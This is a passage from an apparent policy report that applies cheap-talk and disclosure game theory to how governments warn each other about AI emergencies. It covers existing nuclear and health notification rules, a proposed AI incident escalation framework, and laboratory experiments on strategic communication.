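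Even a hazard that would ruin everyone doesn't remove rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that choose how fast to develop. A catastrophe at any company would destroy every company's stake, but arriving first improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the baseline calculation, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A rule holding all of them to the same effort would stretch that to 69 months. When Gan removed the contest for the prize but kept the shared hazard, more than 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and following the rule disappeared. That share is lower under other assumptions, and the inputs describe a scenario rather than the real industry.

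The companies in that model choose speeds and never send warnings, but the reason they race is relevant here. A company gains from racing because it changes who is ahead, and when all the companies slow down together, none of them loses its place. By the same reasoning, a sender has a larger g if it asks the receiver to shut down its data centres than if it proposes that both states disconnect the same kind of machine on the same night.

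The size of the hazard also matters. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can race or pause, where a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone), but lasting restraint is not. At middling risk, either can be an equilibrium. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm slows down out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

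The illustrative model has a similar feature. Take a sender with a stake of 0.8 and a g of 0.2. At a severity of 0.1, the hazard adds 0.08 to the response the sender wants, and rivalry adds 0.2. At a severity of 0.9, the hazard adds 0.72 and rivalry still adds 0.2, so rivalry matters much less to a receiver deciding whether to take a grave warning seriously.

Fudenberg and Koh also found restraint harder to sustain when each firm could hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a firm could build a bigger lead before its rival reacted. The firms' shared interest in avoiding disaster was as strong as before, but neither could check what the other was doing.

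### How existing triggers treat spread

Governments already have rules about when a state must warn others of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak, and researchers have proposed a rule for AI. Each accounts for the spread of the hazard differently.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), adopted five months after Chernobyl, makes the duty to warn depend on an "international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty therefore covers accidents that may send dangerous amounts of radioactive material abroad, but not releases that cross a border in harmless amounts. In the model's terms, the test is whether r could be above zero.

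The test leaves out s. The drafters had little need to include it, because a reactor that contaminates neighbouring countries will almost always contaminate its own as well. An AI emergency that harms other countries may not harm the country where it began, as in the railway signals example.

The IAEA convention requires a state to warn, directly or through the agency, the countries that a nuclear accident has physically affected or may affect, and to do so at once. Article 3 allows states to report other nuclear accidents but does not require it. A state can use the wind to work out which countries to warn. It must also share the weather data that others need to forecast where the release will go, along with monitoring results and the known or assumed cause. Nobody has a comparable forecast for a stolen AI model, which could turn up anywhere with suitable computers.

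The rules for disease are broader. The International Health Regulations oblige governments to report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing them. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the text that took effect for most countries in September 2025. Annex 2 has officials answer four questions:

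1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Governments must report an event if at least two of the answers are yes. They must report every case of four diseases whatever the answers: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.

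An outbreak is reportable if the answer to any two of the four questions is yes. A serious and unusual outbreak therefore qualifies even if nobody sees how it could leave the country, while a risk of spread alone is not enough. This makes sense for a new disease, because officials often don't know how it spreads until it has already done so.

The fourth question is about the prospect of restrictions, which pushes g below zero. A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and exports, so it has a reason to keep quiet. But under Annex 2, the prospect of restrictions counts towards reporting. According to the guidance, even inquiries from foreign officials or journalists can justify answering yes.

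*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria in a fixed order. Applying them to an incident leads to one of three outcomes: escalation, which calls for an international response; an alert, which shares information or offers support; or no action.

Assessors first establish that AI was a cause of the incident. The framework then excludes no field of use, including military use. Next come three immediate triggers, and a yes to any of them means escalation:

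- A system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could do serious harm, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system.

None of the three requires anyone to have been harmed. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that there is little time to stop such events and that no one organisation can see the whole path to harm. A company that discovers a theft will probably not learn what the thieves do next. By contrast, under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

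If no immediate trigger applies, assessors group related incidents and rate the harm on a five-level scale. The top two levels also lead to escalation. Assessors apply the cross-border criterion only to the remaining incidents, so severe harm calls for an international response even if it stays within one country. For milder cases, they consider whether harm has occurred in at least two jurisdictions, whether it is still growing, and how it spreads. Harm can spread through shared dependence on the same model or component, as with the two power grids. The seventh criterion covers contained incidents whose permanent damage has consequences abroad, and the eighth covers near misses, which can lead to an alert.

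Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in no action. The five escalated incidents were two Russian influence operations, psychological harm among users of AI chatbots, the mass creation of sexualised images with xAI's Grok (about 6,700 an hour at the peak), and a cyber-espionage campaign. In that campaign, a state-sponsored hacking group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries.

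That campaign shows why an escalation rule can't replace an estimate of stakes. The harm crossed several borders, so the affected states had good reason to warn one another. But if the hackers did work for Beijing, a warning there would have reached a government that lost nothing from the campaign and probably wanted it to continue.

The test is also small, and its authors acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. None of the ten real incidents was a confirmed theft of model weights or confirmed help with a weapon of mass destruction, so they provide little evidence of how the immediate triggers would work. One of the three incidents that led to no action concerned Israeli military targeting systems, which seems inconsistent with a framework that excludes no field of use.

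### Whether the triggers consider checking

None of these triggers depends on whether a foreign government could check the report, but the surrounding rules do cover checking. WHO can follow up reports from unofficial sources, and governments should tell it about risks abroad that they detect through infected travellers or contaminated goods. But the regulations define "verification" as information that a state provides about events in its own territory, so the government under suspicion supplies the confirmation. WHO can offer to help with an on-site assessment, which the government may decline. If it declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

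The IAEA convention gives affected states a right to ask the notifying state for more information, and that state should answer promptly where practicable. The convention's most direct help with independent checking is for the very few states that have no nuclear activities and border a nuclear state outside the treaty. The agency will study whether a radiation monitoring system is feasible for them.

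In the AI framework, assessors record how confident they are that AI caused an incident. Gomez and Machado also want regulators to map who can observe what, and when. Both measures help the people who decide whether to raise an alarm, but neither shows what a foreign ministry could confirm after receiving it.

Leaving checkability out of a trigger makes sense. If governments had to report only what others could confirm, they could stay silent about a theft that left no trace abroad, and the receiver would lose its only notice of it. Similarly, Gomez and colleagues left out intent because assessors can rarely establish it at the start and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. But a receiver choosing between helping and retaliating needs to know the intent, so once the warning arrives, it must work out which claims it can check.

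### The sorting table

The table below combines the two questions. The row depends on the claim and the column on the hazard, so a single warning usually falls in one column and several rows. Bargaining means the sender has to offer something in return for help. Disclosure theory covers what a sender with proof will choose to show and how a receiver should interpret its silence.

| Grade of the claim | Both harmed (s and r above 0) | Only the sender harmed (r = 0) | Only the receiver harmed (s = 0) | Only third countries harmed (both 0) |
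|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The receiver looks and decides for itself | Bargaining | The receiver looks and decides for itself | Bargaining, possibly with the victims |
| Provable | Disclosure theory | Bargaining, with proof of what help is needed | Disclosure theory; the sender shows only what brings the response closer to g | Bargaining, with proof that may also convince the victims |
| Unprovable | Cheap-talk analysis; words tell the receiver less as the bias grows | Bargaining, since words alone bring no help | Babbling, unless the sender is indifferent | Babbling, and the receiver has no reason to act |

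The analyst should estimate g separately for claims about blame. A government that denies ordering an attack wants to avoid retaliation, so its g is strongly negative for that claim, even if it wants the receiver to respond forcefully to the attack itself.

The boundaries between the columns are also less sharp than they look. A sender with a stake of 0.05 and a rivalry gain of 0.4 shares the hazard, but the response it wants rises only from 0.4 to 0.45 as severity goes from zero to the maximum. Its unprovable claims therefore belong with those of a sender that has no stake.

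## Warnings that cannot be checked about partly shared hazards: cheap-talk analysis

Suppose the government that sent the three-in-the-morning warning will not hand over the attack tool until evening. Its engineers have tested the tool and know how badly it would damage equipment that hospitals in both countries own. The officials who receive the warning must decide by breakfast, from the sender's description alone. They also know that the sender would be glad to see some of their data centres shut down. The hazard is therefore only partly shared, and the officials cannot check the claim about its severity in time.

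Cheap-talk analysis applies when the sender knows something about the hazard that the receiver does not, the receiver cannot check the message, sending it does not itself change either state's payoffs, and the two states' interests partly overlap. When a hazard is partly shared, both states want a stronger response to a worse hazard, but they disagree about how strong it should be.

### Crawford and Sobel's model

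The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, the receiver initially considers every severity θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If both governments have a stake of 1, the receiver's best response is θ and the sender wants θ + g, so the bias b equals g at every severity. Both governments know b. Here b is positive, so the sender wants a stronger response than the receiver would choose.

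Fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every number, a sender facing a severity of 0.5 would report 0.5 + b and get exactly the response it wanted. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender divides the severities into intervals and reveals only which interval the true one falls in. It might say "mild" or "grave", and the receiver would know roughly what range each word covers.

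The boundaries between the intervals have to satisfy a condition. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from u to v and the next from v to w. A receiver that hears the message for the first interval responds with its midpoint, (u + v)/2, and a receiver that hears the message for the second responds with (v + w)/2. A sender at the boundary v must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred the higher one, a sender with a slightly milder hazard would prefer it too, and the boundary would be lower. The sender at v wants a response of v + b, so v + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

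v + b = (u + 2v + w)/4.

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

w − v = (v − u) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one before it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be more than zero, N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The table applies this limit to three sizes of bias. The last column gives the average squared gap between the receiver's response and the true severity.

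| Bias b | Most messages possible | Interval lengths | Receiver's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.1, the sender says "mild" below a severity of 0.3 and "grave" above it, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who observes a severity of 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the words. Without any message, the receiver would always respond with 0.5, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. The two messages reduce that error to 0.031. At a bias of 0.25, the "mild" interval shrinks to nothing, leaving only babbling, in which messages convey no information about severity.

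### Why the worst cases get the vaguest words

At a bias of 0.02, the top message covers a range nine times as wide as the bottom one. The sender can describe small dangers quite exactly, but it has to send the same message for every danger from 0.64 to 1, which includes the cases where precision would help most.

This happens because the sender is always tempted to move up one message, and is deterred only by the prospect of a response stronger than even it wants. The next message up must therefore cover many worse cases, so that the receiver's response to it overshoots what the sender wants. A sender facing a hazard of 0.98 would like to say so, but a sender at 0.95 would also claim 0.98, so the receiver can't treat the number as exact.

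The pattern reverses when the sender wants a weaker response. Dean's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2017), derive this version, in which each interval is shorter than the last. At a bias of −0.1, the split between "mild" and "grave" falls at a severity of 0.7. A government that fears a ban on its AI products would say "mild" about most hazards, so the receiver would learn little from that message. If the government said "grave", the receiver would know that the severity was above 0.7.

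Exaggerating does not get the sender a stronger response on average. The receiver knows b and allows for it, so in each of these equilibria the average response is 0.5, the same as the average severity. The bias makes the responses less accurate, which hurts the sender as well.

Lower stakes make warnings less informative, even when both sides have the same stake. If both stakes equal r, the same derivation holds with g/r in place of b. A rivalry gain of g = 0.1 allows two messages when both stakes are 1, but when both are 0.4, g/r is 0.25 and no message carries information.

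### Agreeing on what the words mean

The limit on N is only a maximum. With a bias of 0.02, there are also equilibria with four, three or two messages, and there is always one in which the receiver ignores everything. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission* that the usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria have no effect here. The sender has no reason to put information into a message that the receiver will ignore, and the receiver is right to ignore a message that contains none.

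Crawford and Sobel expected players to reach the equilibrium with the most messages, because both sides prefer it before they know how severe the hazard is, but two governments would still have to coordinate on it. Blume and colleagues trace this coordination problem back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose example was Paul Revere and the sexton of a Boston church. The two men agreed beforehand that one lantern in the belfry would mean that British troops were coming by land, and two by sea. Agreement, precedent and the obviousness of a signal can each give a word a shared meaning.

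An incident channel could do this with a severity scale that both sides adopt in advance, but five equal levels would fail even at a bias of 0.02. Consider a hazard with a severity of 0.19, just below the top of the lowest level. The sender wants a response of 0.21. The receiver would respond with 0.1 to a level-one report and 0.3 to a level-two report, so the sender reports level two because 0.3 is closer to 0.21. A workable scale would have narrow levels at the bottom and wide ones at the top. At a bias of 0.1, a scale with more than two levels would imply more precision than the reports could provide.

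### When one state is more exposed

Two states will rarely have the same stake in a hazard. Suppose the receiver's stake is 1, the sender's is 0.75 and the rivalry gain is 0.05. For a hazard of severity θ, the receiver wants a response of θ and the sender wants 0.75θ + 0.05. The two agree when the severity is 0.2. The sender wants a slightly larger response than the receiver below that severity and a smaller one above it.

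With a single boundary at v, the receiver responds with v/2 to the weak warning and (1 + v)/2 to the strong one. The sender is indifferent at v if

0.75v + 0.05 = (2v + 1)/4,

which gives v = 0.8. The sender gives the strong warning only for hazards worse than 0.8. The receiver responds with 0.4 to the weak warning and 0.9 to the strong one. If it could see the severity for itself and had to choose between those two responses, it would take the stronger one from 0.65 upwards. For hazards between 0.65 and 0.8, then, the less exposed state gives a weak warning where the receiver needed a strong one. These two states can't sustain a third message.

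Without the rivalry gain, the sender differs from the receiver only in being less exposed. The equation becomes 0.75v = (2v + 1)/4, so v = 1. The sender would never give the strong warning, so its messages carry no information. In this model, a sender with no rivalry gain can inform a more exposed receiver only if its own stake is more than three-quarters of the receiver's. The small rivalry gain in the first case helped communication because it moved the response the sender wanted for grave hazards closer to the one the receiver wanted.

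With the stakes swapped (0.75 for the receiver and 1 for the sender) and a rivalry gain of 0.05, the boundary is 0.22. Given the same two responses, the receiver would want the stronger one only above 0.36, so the sender, now the more exposed state, warns too readily.

*Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) studies biases that change with severity more generally, assuming they are small. When the receiver thinks every severity equally likely, messages get vaguer in the direction of the bias, so closer interests don't always improve communication. One example is a central banker whose announcements lean towards a long-term goal. If the banker is replaced by one who leans less when the true figure is above the goal, announcements about those high figures become vaguer. Similarly, if two governments come to agree about some grave emergencies, their warnings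 about grave emergencies may not all become clearer.

### Laboratory tests

Economists can set the bias in a laboratory and observe how people respond. Cai and Wang (2003) did so at the University of California, Los Angeles, for *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a working paper that Games and Economic Behavior published in 2006. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, took part in three sessions of 28, 32 and 32 people. In each round, a computer paired each participant with someone they would not be paired with again and made one member of each pair the sender. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a number, which could be false. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9.

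Receivers earned the most when their action matched the secret number. Senders earned the most when the action exceeded it by a gap that both players knew. The table compares the best result the theory allows with the actual result. A correlation of 1 means that two numbers move together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Gap | Rounds played by all pairs | Most the theory allows | Secret number and message: predicted, found | Secret number and action: predicted, found |
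|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | Full honesty | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 70 | Two messages | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 390 | Two messages | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | Babbling | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.21 |

As Crawford and Sobel predicted, messages became less informative as the gap grew. But at every gap where their theory predicts some concealment, senders revealed more than it allows. At a gap of 4, when senders sent the number 5, the secret number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44 per cent of cases. On average, receivers trusted the messages too much. At that gap they earned about 66 points a round, but ignoring every message and always choosing 5 would have earned them about 72 on average. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning in a session where the same people played 31 rounds.

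Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants. These players could only send numbers, whereas real warnings are sentences. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, compared the two kinds of message with 74 people at the University of Pittsburgh. The secret number lay between −100 and 100, and the sender wanted the receiver to choose an action 40 or 80 above it. Some senders chose a number with a slider and others typed whatever they liked. Minozzi and Woon expected free text to bring players closer to the theory, but the correlation between secret number and action was higher with text (0.64) than with numbers (0.47). Text also earned players more money, and most of the extra went to senders in the rounds where the theory predicts babbling.

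Minozzi and Woon also noted that 25 years of experiments offer little support for the intervals in Crawford and Sobel's model. Senders mostly add something to the true number. A receiver should subtract from such a sender's number, but if the sender follows the model, the receiver should ask what range of cases the word covers. Officials would need past warnings from the same government to tell which kind of sender they were dealing with.

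Whether these results apply to foreign ministries depends partly on why people reveal so much. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, had players decide in teams of two and recorded the advice teammates gave each other. Most truthful messages were the sensible choice given what the senders expected the receivers to do, and people's honesty in a separate task without an opponent did little to predict their honesty in the game. Personal scruples might not survive inside a government, but expectations explain more of the results than scruples do. Whether the results apply to ministries therefore depends a good deal on what officials believe about the rival ministry, which is hard to guess from a student experiment.

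### Repeated warnings and reputation

Unlike the students in Cai and Wang's experiment, who never met the same partner twice, Washington and Beijing will deal with each other repeatedly. A sender that may need the receiver to believe it next year has a reason to be honest now.

Suppose a sender always tells the truth, and the receiver believes it until it catches a lie, then ignores it for good. An honest sender accepts a response that differs from the one it wants by b, a squared gap of b². One successful lie would remove that gap once. After that, the receiver would always respond with 0.5, which adds 1/12 to the sender's average squared gap in every later emergency. Let δ be the weight the sender puts on the next emergency compared with this one, including the chance that there is one. Honesty pays if

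b² < (1/12) × δ/(1 − δ).

A sender with a bias of 0.1 can be kept honest if δ, the weight it puts on the next emergency, is above about 0.11. At a bias of 0.25, where a one-off warning would carry no information, δ must be about 0.43. These figures assume that the receiver always finds out about a lie. If it catches only one lie in ten, a sender with a bias of 0.1 needs a δ of about 0.55. Severe AI emergencies may be years apart, and a government that expects a war or an election defeat before the next one may have a low δ.

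The threat to stop listening is also weak because, once the receiver has caught a lie, both states would be better off if it started listening again. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare this to a parent who has sworn never to believe a child again. They find that no arrangement that would survive such renegotiation gives the receiver anything close to its best result, so the receiver has to compromise. It might get honest reports but respond somewhat more strongly than it would like, or it might knowingly act on slightly inflated reports as though it believed them.

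In the illustrative model with a bias of 0.1, a receiver could respond to each honest report with θ + 0.04. Its squared error would be 0.0016, about a twentieth of its error with the two-message warnings. But officials would have to defend at home doing more than the emergency requires because a rival wants it.

The laboratory evidence is discouraging. *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020) studies repeated games in which honest reporting was possible in theory, but outcomes were closer to babbling than they usually are between strangers. This was because the players could not agree on how to divide the gains from sharing information. Senders reported honestly when the players did agree on an "information rent", which rewards senders for what they know.

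Receivers also misjudge reputations. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study of forecasters and their evaluators, found that many forecasters reported truthfully even when it was not in their interest, and that evaluators treated an accurate forecast as proof of honesty. That mistake made lying less attractive in the experiment. It could do harm with emergency warnings, because a warning that lets a rival government stop an attack may look like a false alarm.

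### What the model leaves out between governments

In Crawford and Sobel's model the receiver knows the sender's bias, but real governments have to guess it and may even get its sign wrong. If officials can't tell whether a sender's bias is 0.1 or −0.1, they don't know whether "mild" covers severities up to 0.3 or up to 0.7.

The sender in the model also knows the severity exactly. In practice, a foreign ministry may be repeating what an agency heard from a company that wanted to protect its share price. Cai and Wang ran some sessions in which senders had only a rough indication of the secret number, and it made no noticeable difference. But those senders were not passing on an account that someone else had slanted.

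A warning may reach more than one audience. Blume and colleagues describe work by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons on a sender with two audiences. If the sender could be truthful with each audience in private, it could also be truthful with both in public. In some cases it can be truthful only in public, because a lie that would help with one audience would hurt with the other. For example, a government might want a rival, but not the allies who buy its AI products, to think a stolen model is extremely dangerous. A public warning would then be more believable than a private call to the rival. A second audience can also spoil an exchange that would have been honest in private.

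A receiver could ask a second government with different biases. With several senders and several things to report on, complete honesty is usually possible in theory. Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested this in the laboratory and found that receivers usually got only partial information.

Finally, the response in the model is a single number from weak to strong. But a government that hears about an intrusion can help the sender, retaliate against it, or help some parts of it and retaliate against others, and these choices can't all be placed on one scale.

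### Signs that the model does not fit

An analyst who has put a claim in the cheap-talk cell should look for evidence that it belongs elsewhere. The easiest sign to spot is detail that the receiver can test, such as the address of a server or the name of a vulnerable component. Discounting such detail because the sender is biased would be a mistake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such claims in a separate family of models, verifiable disclosure.

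The cheap-talk model also doesn't apply when the sender gives something up to back its warning, such as by first shutting down its own data centres, or when lying would harm the sender, for example because a leak would bring down the minister who lied.

Something similar happens if the sender commits to a warning rule beforehand. The two governments might agree that a monitoring system will send an alert automatically whenever certain conditions are met, so that nobody can soften it at the time. The limit on the number of messages does not apply to such an alert. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) presents a framework that includes cheap talk and disclosure as special cases. In its model, commitment has opposite effects on how much information gets through, depending on whether the receiver can verify the sender's messages.

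If raising the estimate of g from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the answer from two messages to babbling, and nobody can say which estimate is better, the analyst has learned only that words alone may not be enough. The analyst would be wrong to report that the sender's warning is worthless.

The sorter should also ask whether the response the sender wants depends on the truth. It does when the sender reports how severe the hazard is, but not when the sender denies responsibility, because guilty and innocent governments both want to avoid retaliation. No division into intervals can therefore separate the guilty from the innocent, however many other interests the two states share.

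## Warnings that can be checked, in full or in part: evidence, silence and lie detection

The government that sent the three-in-the-morning warning may be willing to hand over the attack tool by evening. Once the receiver's engineers have run it on a hospital pump, officials can judge whether it works without estimating the sender's bias, because that bias doesn't affect the result. A sender with hard evidence can show it or hold it back, but cannot lie about it. If the sender shows none, the receiver has to decide what to infer from the silence.

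### Why staying silent can fail

Some senders would much rather say nothing. Suppose a company sells the same AI system to port operators in two countries, and its own government learns that the system has a dangerous fault. The other government hears a rumour and asks how bad the fault is. The first government has test results that prove the exact severity, but it fears a ban on the company's products and wants the weakest possible response however severe the fault is. The other government could therefore learn nothing from an answer given without evidence.

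The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 that implies this government will show its results anyway. Suppose, as before, that the receiver has a stake of 1, considers every severity from 0 to 1 equally likely and responds with its average estimate.

1. If every government in this position kept quiet, the receiver would respond to silence with 0.5. A government whose results prove a severity below 0.5 would get a weaker response by showing them, so it does.
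2. Silence now comes only from governments with severities above 0.5, and the receiver responds to it with 0.75. Governments between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore gain by showing their results too.
3. Silence now means a severity above 0.75, so the receiver responds with 0.875, and governments just below that figure speak up. Each step halves the range that stays hidden, until silence means a severity of 1.

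This process is called unravelling. The receiver needs to know only what evidence the sender has and whether the sender wants a stronger or weaker response, and doesn't need to trust the sender. If the sender wanted a stronger response, the same steps would run in the other direction, and the receiver would take silence to mean a severity of 0.

Vagueness doesn't help the sender either. In the economist Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the receiver assumes whichever value in a stated range is least favourable to the sender. If the government with the faulty port system proves only that the severity lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the receiver responds as if it were 0.6.

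### When silence is harder to read

The receiver may not know whether the sender has any evidence. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analysed this problem in 1985 for company managers who may or may not have private information. Let q be the probability that the government has test results. It shows them if the severity is below some cutoff h and hides them above it. Silence can come from a government without results, whose average severity is 0.5, or from one hiding results, whose average is (1 + h)/2. The receiver responds to silence with the weighted average of the two. A government exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between showing and hiding, so this average has to equal h:

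h = [(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − h)(1 + h)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − h)].

This simplifies to qh² − 2h + 1 = 0, which gives

h = (1 − √(1 − q))/q.

| Probability q that the sender has evidence | Cutoff h, also the response to silence | Share of all events that the sender knows about and hides | Receiver's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 21% | 0.057 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 25% | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 22% | 0.019 |
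| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

Even when the government has evidence 90% of the time, it hides every event with a severity above 0.76, and these are the events the receiver most needs to hear about. A small doubt about whether the government has evidence is enough to stop the unravelling, because a government with evidence of a severe event can pass for one with no evidence.

Requiring companies to report incidents to their government would raise q. Each increase in q in the table makes the receiver's responses more accurate, but the increase from 0.5 to 0.75 also raises the share of events that the government knows about and hides.

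This hurts a government that really knows nothing. The receiver responds to its silence with 0.59 when q is 0.5 and with 0.76 when q is 0.9, even if the fault is trivial. In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Escudé (2026) makes a similar point about senders that want a stronger response: a receiver that knows a sender can prove good news stops taking the sender's claims of ignorance at face value. A government that wants others to believe it when it says "we don't know" therefore has some reason not to build a good reporting system.

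Showing evidence can also be costly, a case that Robert Verrecchia, another accounting scholar, studied in 1983. Suppose the government certainly has results, but showing them hurts it as much as k extra units of response would. At the cutoff, the severity plus this cost must equal the response to silence:

h + k = (1 + h)/2, so h = 1 − 2k.

At a k of 0.1 the government hides everything above 0.8. At 0.5 or more it shows nothing.

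The sender of the three-in-the-morning message wants a strong response, but handing over the tool gives a rival a working weapon. If that hurts the sender as much as losing k units of response, it hands over the tool only when the severity is above 2k. When k is 0.2, the sender keeps the tool back for any severity below 0.4, and officials who receive no tool should respond with 0.2. Treating the refusal as proof of a hoax would be a mistake, though a smaller one than responding as if the tool had arrived and worked.

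Silence is also ambiguous if the receiver can't tell which way the sender is biased. Suppose the sender always has evidence, can show it without penalty, and is equally likely to want the strongest response or the weakest. If the receiver responds to silence with 0.5, a sender that wants a strong response shows anything above 0.5 and hides the rest, while one that wants a weak response does the opposite. Half of all events therefore stay hidden. The receiver's average estimate after silence is still 0.5, so it has no reason to change its response.

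Finally, the argument assumes that each sender could prove its case. A government that denies ordering an attack usually can't prove that it didn't, so the receiver can infer nothing from its failure to offer proof.

### When a lie has a price

Much of what one government tells another falls between a bare assertion and hard evidence. The sender could lie, but forging a log takes work, and a leak might later expose the forgery. In Kartik's paper, cheap talk and hard evidence are opposite ends of a scale, and the cost of lying determines where a message falls between them.

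Suppose the sender wants a response that exceeds the severity by b. It loses the square of the gap between the response it gets and the one it wants, plus w times the square of the size of its lie, where a larger w means a heavier penalty for lying. In the equilibria Kartik focuses on, almost every sender exaggerates. The exaggeration starts at zero for the mildest hazards and rises towards b/w as severity increases.

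With a bias of 0.1 and a w of 0.5, a sender facing a severity of 0.5 claims about 0.69. The receiver expects the exaggeration and responds with 0.5. The sender would do no better by telling the truth, because the receiver would take a claim of 0.5 to mean a severity of about 0.32. Above a severity of about 0.76, every sender claims the maximum, and the receiver responds with 0.88. Claims are still imprecise about the worst hazards, but much less so than in cheap talk. The receiver's expected squared error is about 0.001, compared with 0.031 for the two messages that cheap talk allows at the same bias.

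Officials could use this method only if they knew both b and w. A government that lies freely and one that fears exposure might send the same number but mean different things by it. Kartik suggests that lying costs could help explain why people in cheap-talk experiments reveal more than the theory predicts.

### When the receiver catches some lies

A receiver may sometimes notice that a claim is false without learning the truth, for example because an intercepted message contradicts it. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds this possibility to a cheap-talk model. The sender still wants a response that exceeds the severity by b, and the receiver detects any false claim with a known probability. Full honesty can be an equilibrium even if that probability is small, as long as b is 0.25 or less.

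At a bias of 0.1, a detection chance of about 4 per cent is enough to deter lying. Suppose the receiver responds with 0 when it catches a false claim of 0.5 or more, and with 1 when it catches a lower one. A sender facing a severity of 0.5 wants a response of 0.6. If it tells the truth, the squared gap between the response it wants and the one it gets is 0.01. If it claims 0.6 and the detection chance is 5 per cent, it usually gets the response it wants, but one time in twenty it gets a response of 0, which is a squared gap of 0.36. The average squared gap from lying is therefore 0.018, so the sender tells the truth. At a detection chance of 2 per cent, the average falls to about 0.007, so the sender lies.

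The chance of detection needed for full honesty rises with the bias, to 20 per cent at a bias of 0.2 and 50 per cent at 0.25. At biases above 0.25, full honesty is possible only if the receiver catches every lie.

Very reliable detection can also prevent full honesty. At a bias of 0.1 and a detection chance of 99 per cent, a government facing a severity of 0.9 could claim 0.1 in the hope of being caught, because the receiver would almost certainly respond with 1, which is what the government wants. If the receiver instead responded with 0 when it caught a false claim of 0.1, a government with no hazard could safely claim 0.1, since it would get either the response it wanted or the one it would have got by being honest. The problem disappears when senders may state a range instead of an exact number, and full honesty is then possible at every detection chance above the minimum.

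These results show that honesty is possible but don't guarantee it, because the less informative cheap-talk outcomes usually remain equilibria too. Honesty also depends on officials being willing to do nothing about a hazard because the sender exaggerated it, even though a government that reports a hazard of 0.6 may well face one of 0.5. Few ministers would want to defend doing nothing if a hospital were then attacked.

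### A sender that sets its warning rule in advance

Better lie detection can leave the receiver no better off if the sender decides beforehand how often to mislead. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, studied a sender that commits to a warning rule before it knows the facts. In their model, the receiver chooses between two responses, and the sender always prefers the same one.

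Their reasoning applies to the officials who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a gang had the model. Suppose the officials will disconnect the data centre only if that probability reaches 50 per cent. The sender wants it disconnected in any case, so it builds an automatic system that always sends an alert when the gang has the model, and also sends one in 25 per cent of the cases where the gang does not. True and false alerts are then equally common, so an alert raises the probability to 50 per cent, and the officials disconnect the data centre.

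Suppose the officials learn to spot half of the false alerts. If the sender changed nothing, two-thirds of the remaining alerts would be true. The sender can therefore double its rate of false alerts, to 50 per cent, and half of the alerts that get past the officials will again be false. The sender gets its way as often as before, and the officials have gained nothing from their investment.

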